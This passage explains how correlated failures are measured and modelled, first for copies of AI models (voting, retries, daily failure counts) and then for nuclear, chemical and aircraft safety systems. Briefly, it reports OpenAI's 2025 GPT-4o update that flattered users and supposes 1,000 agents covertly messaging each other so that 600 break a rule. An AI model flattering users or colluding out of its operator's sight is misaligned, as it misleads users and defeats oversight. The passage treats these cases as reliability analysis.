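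Three copies with an error correlation of 0.80 have 1.15 effective votes, and no number of copies can exceed 1.25. Three different models with a correlation of 0.42 have 1.63 effective votes, and the limit is 2.4. In Chen's test, three different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best model, and they were more accurate in all 60 random splits of the samples. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant when the answers were combined another way, and also on a mathematics test where the different models' errors were more correlated.

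On the programming problems, all five runs had the same outcome about 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, failed on 13% of runs and had a correlation of 0.66, so when one of its runs failed, another run on the same problem failed about 71% of the time. Rerunning it would have been a poor check on its work, even though its correlation was among the lowest in the study.

Copies can have a low correlation and still usually fail together. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.30, is for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it failed on 93% of runs. If one run failed there, a second failed about 95% of the time. The runs also differed in more than their sampling, because web searches can return different pages and the researchers counted timeouts as wrong answers. Agents given the same question therefore may not receive the same input, which may lower their correlation.

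The correlation also depends on the mix of inputs. If a model fails half the time on every question of a hard test, θ doesn't vary and the correlation is zero. If such questions make up only 2% of demands and the model never fails on the rest, the correlation is 0.49, as in the earlier example of varying difficulty. A correlation measured on a benchmark therefore may not hold under a different operational profile.

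### Voting and retrying with one model

As more copies of a model vote, the result approaches the answer the model gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the vote's accuracy on each problem tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

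Voting has sometimes helped far more. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting among samples of one model raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It argues that the samples' errors must have been closer to independent than to fully correlated. But voting can produce a gain this large even when errors are substantially correlated. Suppose a model is always right on 35% of questions, always wrong on 20%, and right 60% of the time on the remaining 45%. A vote among many runs gets nearly all of that last group right, which raises accuracy from 62% to 80%, even though the correlation between two runs is 0.54.

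Operators have tried to make copies differ more, with little success.

- **Temperature:** When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to as much as 1.0, the error of a team changed by about 1% at most.
- **Prompts:** *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics competition in which giving each voter a different reasoning strategy didn't help. No change of prompt moved the score by more than about two points, while a stronger model added eight.
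- **Discussion:** In the estimation study, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93% and left the error they had in common almost unchanged. The instances became much more alike without becoming much more accurate.

Retrying is easier than voting, because an operator who can recognise a correct result needs only one success. Even so, a computer-use agent based on GPT-5 failed all ten attempts on about 22% of tasks, according to figures in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). It succeeded on all ten attempts on 36%, so, taking both figures together, its average failure rate was at most 60%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail on only 0.6% of tasks.

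The benefit of further retries depends on how θ is distributed. Zhou and colleagues described each model's θ with a *beta distribution*, a two-parameter family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters u and v, the average of θ is u/(u + v), and the correlation between two runs is 1/(u + v + 1). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, u is 0.07 and v is 0.43, which puts θ near 0 or 1 on most problems.

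*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives from this that the probability that all k attempts fail eventually falls in proportion to k^−v, instead of exponentially. With the values for Gemini 3.1 Pro, five attempts all fail on 6.6% of problems, and fifty all fail on 2.4%. The 2.4% is an extrapolation, since Zhou and colleagues made only five attempts, and it would be too low if the model can never solve some of the problems.

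### Different inputs with a shared trigger

When copies serve different users, the relevant quantity is the number of failures in a period, such as a day. If each of the day's n requests fails independently with probability μ, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with variance nμ(1 − μ). A shared trigger raises the failure probability on some days, which makes the variance larger.

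The *beta-binomial* model captures this by giving each day its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Requests on the same day are independent once that probability is fixed, but over many days they have a correlation ρ = 1/(u + v + 1). The variance becomes

Variance = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the same one that reduces the effective number of votes. To fit the model, an analyst calculates the mean and variance of the daily counts and solves for ρ.

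Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and averages 10 failures. A binomial count would have a variance of 10, but the variance in the logs is 60. Then 1 + 9,999ρ = 6, so ρ is 0.0005, with u about 2 and v about 1,997. The correlation between any two requests is almost too small to detect, but 30 or more failures occur on about one day in 40, compared with one day in four million under the binomial model.

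The effect grows with the size of the service. At a million requests a day and the same failure rate, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 32 if failures are independent and about 700 if their correlation is 0.0005.

Extra variation can have causes other than a shared trigger in the AI model. For example, the failure count will vary if users send harder requests on weekdays than at weekends. Fitting the statistical model separately for each type of request and day of the week can reduce this problem. The fit also describes only the kind of variation that appears in the logs. A hundred ordinary days provide almost no information about a day on which most requests fail, and a smooth beta curve can make such a day look practically impossible.

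### Changes that reach every copy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked favourable. The update changed the model's behaviour for all users at once, although it didn't spoil every conversation. It raised the difficulty function θ on many inputs together, so users with unrelated requests became more likely to get bad answers on the same days.

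Estimating how often an update causes serious trouble requires counting updates, because repeated runs and models fitted to ordinary days can't provide the estimate. A service may make only a few large updates a year, however many requests it handles. If 1 of 10 observed updates caused serious trouble, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from 0.3% to 45%. Outages and corrupted data sources need the same kind of count, along with a record of how many instances each event reached and for how long.

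Counting affected instances is harder when they can communicate. Suppose 1,000 agents run the same model on the same task. Their operator intends them to work separately, but they find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break the same rule.

Some of the 600 agents that broke the rule may have done so because they had the same weights and faced the same task, and others because of messages from agents that had already started. So 600 out of 1,000 is not the probability that a copy of the model breaks the rule on its own. An investigator could separate the two causes by looking at what each agent did before it read anything from another. Even a clean split would only describe how widespread the behaviour was in one incident, and the 1,000 agents would still count as a single observation for estimating how often such incidents occur.

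## How do engineers model common-cause failure?

Engineers model common-cause failure by dividing a component's failure probability into a part due to causes that affect it alone and parts due to causes it shares with other components. The simplest model, the beta factor, has one shared part and assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. Three other models allow for causes that disable only some of the components. They need more data, but joint failures are so rare that a single doubtful event can noticeably change the result.

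### Named causes and leftover causes

Plant engineers usually start with a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into combinations of smaller failures, each with its own probability. They can include a shared cause explicitly in the tree. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure, either because they share a pipe connection that clogs or because a technician miscalibrated both. If engineers know roughly how often each cause occurs, they can model it as a *common shock*, an event that makes every member of a group fail at once.

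Engineers can't list every shared cause of failure, so they add events to the fault tree that stand for all the shared causes they haven't named. They estimate the probability of these events from records of past joint failures. An analyst who has already included clogged connections by name should exclude the failures they caused from this estimate, or the model will count them twice.

We can compare the models using the following invented record of 100 failure events in groups of four identical pumps. Each event was found by starting all four pumps in a group together.

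| Pumps that failed in the event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 90 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Pump failures | 90 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 116 |

### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it is perhaps still the most common model across industries. Let Q be the probability that one component fails on a demand. As in the earlier example of three AI instances, the beta factor (β) is the share of Q that is due to common causes:

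Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part is independent of the other components, and the second part disables all of them together. If a group of n components works as long as at least one of them does, then

P(group fails) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)^n + βQ

With the numbers from that example, Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Components | All fail independently | All fail from a shared cause | Group fails |
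|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00000081 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0001 | 0.000100 |

Adding a second component cuts the group's failure probability by a factor of about ten. Adding a third lowers it by less than 1%, whereas halving β would halve it.

The model is popular because it needs only one number besides Q, and engineers without joint-failure data can take that number from a checklist. Its weakness is the assumption that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Rausand and Lundteigen report that in practice a shared cause often disables only some of the components. Under the model's assumption, shared causes add βQ to the group's failure probability however many components have to work. If two of the three components have to work, the group fails with probability 3((1 − β)Q)² + βQ, or 0.000102, hardly more than if one were enough.

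In the pump record, 26 of the 116 pump failures occurred in events involving more than one pump, so β is 26/116, or 0.22. The share of *events* involving more than one pump is lower, at 10%, because each joint event includes several pump failures. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that all four pumps fail together is then 0.22Q, although only two of the ten joint events involved all four.

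### The multiple Greek letter model

The *multiple Greek letter model* adds a parameter for each further component that a shared cause might disable. If one of four pumps has failed, β is still the probability that the cause also disabled at least one other pump. γ is the probability that it disabled at least two others, given that it disabled at least one, and δ is the probability that it disabled all three others, given that it disabled at least two.

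Of the 26 pump failures in joint events, 14 happened in events with three or four pumps, so γ = 14/26 = 0.54. Of those 14, eight happened in events with all four, so δ = 8/14 = 0.57. The probability that all four pumps fail together is

βγδQ = 0.22 × 0.54 × 0.57 × Q = 0.07Q

which is less than a third of the beta-factor estimate. If γ and δ were both 1, the two models would be identical.

With more parameters, there is soon little data to estimate each one. The 14 pump failures used to estimate δ happened in only four events, so treating them as independent observations would make the estimate seem much more certain than it is.

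The Norwegian PDS method for safety systems uses a related shortcut, which Per Hokstad developed. It starts from the beta factor for a pair of components and adds the probability that a third component has also failed when the first two have. If this probability is 0.5, all three components fail together with probability 0.5βQ. Each of the three pairs also has probability 0.5βQ of failing without the third component, so the probability that at least two components fail is 2βQ. A group that needs only one of its three components is a quarter as likely to fail from a shared cause as a group that needs two, whereas the beta-factor model gives both groups the same probability. The added probabilities come from expert judgement.

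### The binomial failure rate model

The *binomial failure rate model*, which Vesely proposed in 1977, describes how the joint failures come about. Shocks, such as power surges, hit the group at random times at an average rate ν. Each shock disables each component with probability p, independently of the others. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from n, the probability that a shock disables exactly k of them is

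C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The earlier example of an out-of-date document followed this pattern, with p = 0.1.

Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with three safety components. Each component fails independently five times per million hours. Shocks arrive ten times per million hours, and each shock disables each component with probability 0.2. Engineers test the group once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and a failed component stays unnoticed until the test. A shock disables all three components with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Such a failure lasts half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, so these failures make the group unavailable about 0.035% of the time (0.008 × 0.00001 × 4,380 = 0.00035).

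| Components that must work | Unavailable through independent failures | Unavailable through shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.00002 | 0.00035 | 0.00037 |
| Two of three | 0.0019 | 0.0046 | 0.0065 |

Unlike the beta-factor model, this model gives very different shared parts for the two arrangements. The simple sum is too low because it leaves out mixed cases, such as a shock that disables two components in the same year that the third fails by itself. Including every combination raises the total for the first arrangement from 0.00037 to about 0.00055.

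A single value of p also makes it hard to explain events that disable the whole group. In the pump record, about 20 shocks with p = 1/3 would account for all the events in which two or three pumps failed. They would also cause eight of the single failures, and four of the shocks would disable no pumps. But they would produce only 0.25 events in which all four pumps failed, and the record contains two. Analysts therefore often add *lethal shocks*, which disable every component and have their own rate. For the pumps, 1.75 lethal shocks would account for the difference.

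This version has four adjustable numbers (the independent failure rate, the shock rate, p and the lethal rate) to match the four counts in the pump record, so its exact fit is no evidence for it. Shocks might instead differ in strength. If half of them were harmless and the other half disabled each pump with probability 2/3, the average probability would still be 1/3, but a shock would disable all four pumps eight times as often as if p were always 1/3.

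Rausand and Lundteigen see estimating ν as the main difficulty, because the count must include shocks that disabled nothing. In their example with three components, 51% of shocks would leave no failure to record. An analyst can infer the number of unrecorded shocks from the recorded failures, but a small change in the data can change the result substantially. Twelve double failures and one triple failure in groups of three imply that p is 0.2 and that 125 shocks occurred. With one more triple failure, the same calculation gives p = 0.33 and only 54 shocks.

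### The alpha factor model

The *alpha factor model* doesn't describe a mechanism. It records how failure events divide between those that involve one component, two components, and so on. For a group of m components, α_k is the fraction of events in which exactly k fail:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_m)

where n_k is the number of events with k failures. For the pumps, the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02.

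A fault tree needs probabilities for particular sets of components, such as "pumps A and B fail and the others don't". Let Q_k be this probability for a particular set of k components. The model assumes that it is the same for every set of that size. Any one of four pumps belongs to three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four, so its total failure probability is

Q = Q_1 + 3Q_2 + 3Q_3 + Q_4

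Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, explain why engineers seldom estimate these probabilities directly. They usually have a large set of records on single components and a much smaller one on joint failures. The alpha factor model lets them use the large set for Q and the small one for the alpha factors. If all components undergo testing together, the conversion is

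Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q

where α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + ... + mα_m is the average number of components that fail per event. For the pumps, it is 1.16.

| Pumps failing (k) | α_k | Q_k, for one particular set | Number of such sets | Probability that exactly k fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.776Q | 4 | 3.10Q |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.034Q | 6 | 0.21Q |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.017Q | 4 | 0.07Q |
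| 4 | 0.02 | 0.069Q | 1 | 0.07Q |

The multiple Greek letter model also gave 0.07Q for all four pumps. The two models always give the same estimates of this kind from the same record, but the uncertainty is easier to calculate with alpha factors because each event counts once.

Whether the beta-factor model overestimates the risk of failure depends on how many pumps the plant needs. The table below ignores the chance that separate failures coincide, which is negligible if Q is small.

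| Pumps the plant needs | Group fails when | Beta-factor model | Alpha factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | all four fail | 0.22Q | 0.07Q |
| 2 of 4 | three or more fail | 0.22Q | 0.14Q |
| 3 of 4 | two or more fail | 0.22Q | 0.34Q |

The beta-factor model overstates the risk about threefold if the plant needs only one pump. If the plant needs three, the model understates the risk by about a third because it ignores causes that disable just two or three pumps.

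### Why the test schedule matters

The conversion above applies to *non-staggered* testing, in which engineers test all the components at about the same time. In *staggered* testing, they test one component at a time and check the others only if it fails. NUREG/CR-5485, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline on common-cause modelling, has a separate formula for this case:

Q_k = [1 / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × α_k × Q

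If the pump record had come from staggered tests, the probability that all four pumps fail together would be 0.02Q instead of 0.07Q, and the beta factor would be 0.10 instead of 0.22.

This is because joint failures have more chances to appear when tests are staggered. The model treats every test as a new opportunity to fail. If engineers test two pumps together 1,000 times, a joint failure has 1,000 chances to occur. If they test each pump separately 1,000 times, a joint failure can appear in any of the 2,000 tests, since testing either pump would reveal it, but a failure of the first pump alone still has only 1,000 chances. Staggered tests therefore produce about twice as many joint failures of a pair for the same number of single failures, and the formula has to correct for that.

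*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) applies both formulas to emergency diesel generators in American nuclear plants. Operators test these one at a time so that a backup remains available, and if one fails they have to check the other within 24 hours. For pairs of generators, the data contain about 145 single failures to start and one joint failure. The non-staggered formula gives a joint-failure probability of 0.014Q, and the staggered formula gives 0.007Q. This difference does not appear in the paper's final table of probabilities because the non-staggered figures there leave out the factor k, which is 2 for a pair.

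The schedule is clear for diesel generators, but for other equipment it may vary within a single plant. The industry's failure data generally don't record it, so an analyst often has to assume one schedule or the other. The wrong assumption changes the estimate about twofold for a pair, and the error can be greater for larger groups, as with the pumps.

Some plants also stagger their tests without checking the other components after a failure. A single cause may then show up as separate failures weeks apart, and the analyst has to work out whether they share a cause.

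### Estimating a share from very few events

In the pump record, all four pumps failed together in only two of 100 events. The 95% interval for α_4 therefore runs from 0.2% to 7%, and the probability that all four fail together could be anywhere from about 0.01Q to 0.2Q. Many real records contain no event in which the whole group failed. The simple estimate of α_4 is then zero, which no careful engineer would use for a safety system.

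The usual remedy is a Bayesian *prior*, a starting estimate that the data then adjust. The prior works like a set of imaginary events added to the real ones. If it is worth s events, of which a share t_k involve k components, and the record contains N real events, the estimate becomes

α_k = (n_k + s × t_k) / (N + s)

Troffaes and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters, using a group of four components with 36 recorded events. Thirty-five events involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. A prior weighted as ten events, which assumes that 0.5% of events disable the whole group, gives α_4 = 0.05/46, or about 0.001. A prior weighted as four events, which assumes that all four kinds of event are equally common, gives α_4 = 1/40, or 0.025, about 23 times as high.

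The second prior is implausible, since nobody who knows the equipment would expect a quarter of all failure events to disable the whole group. But the comparison shows that the record barely constrains α_4. Troffaes and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible priors, each given the weight of between one and ten events, and reporting the lowest and highest results, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

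### Impact vectors

Real reports are often less clear about an event's extent and cause than the examples so far. A maintenance crew may find one pump seized and two others with worn bearings, and be unable to tell whether the worn pumps would have started in an emergency. Analysts record such an event with an *impact vector*, a list of the probabilities that it amounted to a failure of zero components, one, two, and so on.

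One event in Degonish's data concerns a group of five diesel generators. One had failed, and each of the other four was slightly degraded, which the analysts treated as a 10% chance of failure. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the four would have failed is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The full impact vector is:

| Generators counted as failed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
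| Probability | 0 | 0.656 | 0.292 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

The analyst then adds these numbers to the event counts, which no longer have to be whole numbers. The event contributes 0.656 to n_1, 0.292 to n_2, and so on.

Most plants don't have five generators, so analysts also translate events between groups of different sizes. To find what this event implies for a pair, imagine picking two of the five generators at random. If two of the five failed, the chance of picking exactly those two is 1 in 10. If three failed, the chance that both picks are among them is 3 in 10, for four it is 6 in 10, and for five it is certain. Weighting these chances by the impact vector gives

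0.292 × 0.1 + 0.049 × 0.3 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.046

The event therefore counts as 0.046 of a joint failure in the record for pairs, and the same method gives 0.468 of a single failure. Translating from pairs to larger groups is harder because the analyst has to assume how far the cause would have spread.

Analysts may also be unsure whether failures shared a cause. Suppose two pumps failed on the same day, and the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that they failed for the same reason. The event then adds 0.7 to the count of double failures. There is a 30% chance that the two failures were unrelated, so the event also adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the count of single failures. Analysts make a similar adjustment when the failures were some time apart and might not have coincided in an emergency.

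Impact vectors are better than forcing every doubtful event into one category, but the probabilities in them are still judgements. In the pump record, suppose an analyst gives one of the two events in which all four pumps failed a 50% chance of being a shared failure and a 50% chance of being four separate failures. The count n_4 falls to 1.5 and n_1 rises to 92, so this one judgement lowers the estimated probability that all four pumps fail together by a quarter, from 0.069Q to 0.052Q.

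### Similar components, a stable environment and a representative past

In their basic form, all four models assume that the components in a group are interchangeable. An analyst can drop this assumption, for example if one pump is older than the rest, but the formulas become much more complicated. As a shortcut for unlike components, analysts commonly use the geometric mean of the failure rates in the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen caution that this can give unrealistic results if the rates are far apart. Suppose one gas detector fails once per million hours and another fails 400 times. The geometric mean is 20, so with β = 0.1 the model predicts two joint failures per million hours, which is impossible because the better detector fails only once in that time.

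The analyst also has to decide which components belong in the group. Too narrow a group may leave out a real connection, while too broad a group attributes shared failures to components that have little in common. The NRC warns that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for joint failure. It lists the choice of groups among the areas that may need revised guidance, along with failures that affect more than one reactor.

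The models also assume that conditions stay much the same. In the binomial failure rate model, for instance, shocks arrive at a constant average rate. If most of them come during winter storms, the annual average will be too low in January and too high in July. Some shared causes also act gradually. Heat or vibration can wear out several components over weeks, so that they fail one after another. A test that catches the first failure may then give engineers time to save the rest, which a model of simultaneous failure doesn't account for.

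Finally, the models treat past events as a sample of future ones, although engineers usually try to remove the cause of a serious joint failure. If both events that disabled all four pumps came from a bearing that the manufacturer has since redesigned, keeping them in the record probably overstates the present risk. Deleting them would lower the estimated risk of losing all four pumps to zero, which is surely too low, because the new bearing may have undiscovered faults.

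One response is to take the causes of past failures into account. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version of the alpha factor model that does this explicitly. An engineer who knows why a pump failed could then estimate how often failures with that cause spread to other pumps, instead of using an average over all causes. But dividing the record by cause leaves fewer events for each estimate. If the ten joint events in the pump record were split evenly among five causes, there would be two for each.

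## Where do engineers get their common-cause numbers?

Engineers get most common-cause numbers from records of past failures or from checklists that turn features of a design into a beta factor. When they have neither, they often assume a beta factor of 10%. American nuclear plants keep unusually detailed records, yet the published figure for motor-driven pumps that fail to start is based on four joint failures. Aircraft engineers rely less on such numbers and more on showing that no shared fault can disable every channel. For redundant control software, the US nuclear regulator still has no factor based on operating experience.

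### The nuclear event database

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of joint failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts search the failure reports that plants send to the NRC and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four conditions for including an event:

- Two or more components in one system of one plant failed or deteriorated.
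- They did so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
- A single shared cause was responsible, and the rest of the group was susceptible to it too.
- The fault did not lie in outside equipment, such as a shared power supply.

Analysts then grade how badly each component had deteriorated, how close together the failures came and how likely they were to share a cause. These grades determine the event's impact vector, which divides a doubtful event among the counts of single, double and larger failures. The database contains proprietary information, so outsiders can't check these judgements and can see only the resulting estimates. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists nine editions of these estimates.

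For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the records from 2006 to 2020 contain four joint events and about 340 single failures. Converted to a pair of pumps, they amount to 1.35 double failures among 146 failure events. The data alone would therefore put α_2, the fraction of events in which both pumps fail, at 0.0092. The laboratory combines them with a prior in which α_2 is 0.0205 and which has the weight of about 23 events:

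α_2 = (1.35 + 23 × 0.0205) / (146 + 23) = 0.0108

The 90% interval runs from 0.0017 to 0.026, so the upper end is 15 times the lower end.

The prior comes from failures of all types of component between 1997 and 2015, so failures from 2006 to 2015 are counted twice. This probably does little harm here, because the prior draws on thousands of failures but has the weight of only 23. The prior matters more when a component has few recorded failures of its own. Only five American plants have two or more steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators in an emergency. The 2006–2020 data contain no failures to start for these pumps, so their published α_2 is 0.0205, the same as in the prior.

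Estimates for larger groups also depend on the assumed chance that a cause will reach an additional component. In 2003 the laboratory lowered this value from 0.85 to 0.50 because it judged the old one far too pessimistic.

### Fewer events, heavier priors

Joint failures in American nuclear plants have become much rarer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the following counts in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. In a complete event, every component in the group failed outright, at the same time and from the same cause.

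| Period | All joint events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The share of joint failures, α_2, has fallen along with their count. It was 0.041, twice the present value, in the laboratory's earlier prior, which used data from 1991 to 2005. The counts alone don't show this drop, since α_2 would have stayed the same if single failures had declined just as fast.

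This is good for safety but makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. Two complete events in four years are compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from 0.06 to 1.8 a year. The estimates also exclude some of the events in the table. According to Wishart and colleagues, 53 of the joint events from 2006 to 2020 were settings that had drifted out of tolerance, which the NRC leaves out when it calculates alpha factors.

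The laboratory could use older data, but plants failed more often then, so it has moved the starting date forward several times. The next update will cover 2011 to 2025 and drop 2006 to 2010, which had more events. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and think it may need a new method.

With so few events, the choice of prior matters more. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) replaced the single prior with separate ones for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The table shows the effect on α_2 for a pair of components.

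| Component and failure | General prior | Specific prior | Estimate with general prior | Estimate with specific prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps fail to start | 0.0205 | 0.0112 | 0.0108 | 0.0097 |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps (motor-driven) fail to start | 0.0205 | 0.0112 | 0.0365 | 0.0246 |
| Motor-operated valves fail to open or close | 0.0205 | 0.0354 | 0.0036 | 0.0037 |
| Intake screens clog | 0.0205 | 0.0968 | 0.146 | 0.271 |

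The new prior hardly changes the estimates for motor-driven pumps in general or for motor-operated valves, because both have plenty of data. The estimate for auxiliary feedwater pumps falls by a third. The published figures imply that these pumps had only one double failure among about 17 events, while the pump prior carries as much weight as 43 events.

The intake screens, which keep debris out of the cooling water, show the opposite problem. Roughly 30% of their failure events were joint, but the general prior pulled the estimate down to half that. The prior specific to strainers carries the weight of fewer than four events, so the estimate stays much closer to the data. Ma and colleagues recommend using the specific priors starting with the next update.

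### Sorting failures by cause

The laboratory also publishes alpha factors for each type of cause. Ma and colleagues give an overall α_2 of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, nearly the same as the 2022 figure. The value is 0.0347 for failures with an environmental cause, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0152 for design faults. The overall value is lower than all three because most failures have other causes, such as wear, which seldom disable two pumps at once.

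Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor maker Westinghouse, doubt that the database can support such distinctions, because it allows only one cause per event and failures often have several. They cite a pump that failed because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly. An analyst could reasonably blame the environment or human error, and the choice affects both alpha factors.

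The coding is also inconsistent. In one case, the joint event is coded as an installation error, while the two individual failures are coded as an inadequate procedure. About 438 single failures have an unknown cause, but only two joint events do. Wishart and colleagues suggest that analysts may investigate joint failures more thoroughly. If so, many single failures are missing from the categories with known causes, and the alpha factors for those categories are too high.

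Wishart and colleagues also object to how the database treats extreme conditions, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake. These conditions produced 21 joint events and about 64 single failures, which puts α_2 at 0.219, ten times the general prior. They would remove such events from the alpha factors and model them as consequences of the storm or debris. This makes sense because the failures cluster in conditions that can also shut down the reactor. But removing them lowers the calculated risk, so it is safe only if the plant's fault tree includes the storm explicitly.

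About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20. The error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so the true value could be more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues regard such estimates as undetermined and would ask experts instead. Ma and colleagues also prefer the component-specific priors for now and report that no further research on the cause-specific factors is planned.

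Expert judgement also fills gaps in what the database covers. The database records failures one reactor at a time, although neighbouring reactors may share equipment and maintenance crews. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reports that a search of 341 joint events found ten that affected two reactors at one site, six of them involving strainers. The NRC's interim solution is to multiply the ordinary alpha factors by 0.1. This lowers the probability that all four diesel generators at a two-reactor site fail, given that one has failed, from 0.0017 to 0.00017. The NRC acknowledges that its search could have missed cases, such as one component failing at each reactor from the same cause.

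### Checklists

Most chemical plants have nothing like the NRC's database. Their engineers often use a checklist from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The checklist, in Annex D of Part 6, covers eight subjects: separation, diversity, the complexity and maturity of the design, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, control of the environment and environmental testing. One question is whether the cables of redundant channels run along separate routes.

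Each favourable answer earns points in one or both of two columns, X and Y. Column X is for measures that work better when the system tests itself automatically, because the test may reveal the first failure before the shared cause reaches the next channel. For failures that these automatic tests can't detect, the score is

S = X + Y

For failures that they can detect, it is

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

where Z ranges from 0 to 2 and increases with the coverage and frequency of the tests. The engineer then looks up the beta factor for a pair of channels:

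| Score | Control electronics | Sensors and final elements, such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the electronics score 30 in column X and 20 in column Y. The total is 50, so β is 2%. If Z is 1.5, the score for detectable failures is 30 × 2.5 + 20 = 95, and β for those failures is 1%. For three channels, the standard multiplies β by 0.5 if one working channel is enough and by 1.5 if two must work.

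According to the standard, the scores come from engineering judgement. A company could check the resulting beta factor against its own failures, but it would need roughly 800 failures to reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. The steps in the table are also abrupt. Raising a sensor's score from 69 to 71 can cut its beta factor from 5% to 2%.

An unsigned blog post, *Typical Common Cause?*, raises two further objections. Engineers fill in the checklist during design, before anyone has built, operated or maintained the system. And companies with poor safety practices are likely to overrate their own maintenance, which gives them a low beta factor and lets them justify a weaker design.

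The Unified Partial Method, from the British nuclear industry, works similarly. An engineer grades eight features of a system, including separation, safety culture and how well people understand the design. Each grade contributes part of the beta factor, and the total can range from about 0.1% to 30%. The worst pair of sensors would therefore get a beta factor three times as high as under IEC 61508. Both checklists are useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, but neither is precise enough to show that a system narrowly meets a numerical target.

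### Aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft engineers have a safety target that they could not meet with any realistic beta factor. American and European rules require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic failure.

Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both in the same hour would be catastrophic. The target is to lose both no more than once in a billion hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the target. With a beta factor of 1%, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The beta factor would have to be below 0.01% to meet the target, but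 the lowest value in the IEC table is 0.5%.

ARP4761A, the aerospace industry's guideline for safety assessment, therefore includes a *common mode analysis*:

1. Engineers find every place in the fault tree where the calculation treats failures as independent.
2. For each one, they list ways in which a single error or event could cause all the failures, such as a mistaken requirement, a software error, a faulty production batch or a maintenance mistake.
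3. They look for evidence that the design prevents each of these, for instance because the channels have different suppliers.
4. If the evidence is missing, they change the design or justify leaving it as it is.

Companion analyses cover equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft and outside threats such as a burst tyre. Engineers don't usually assign a probability to software errors. Instead, they follow a stricter development process when an error could have worse consequences.

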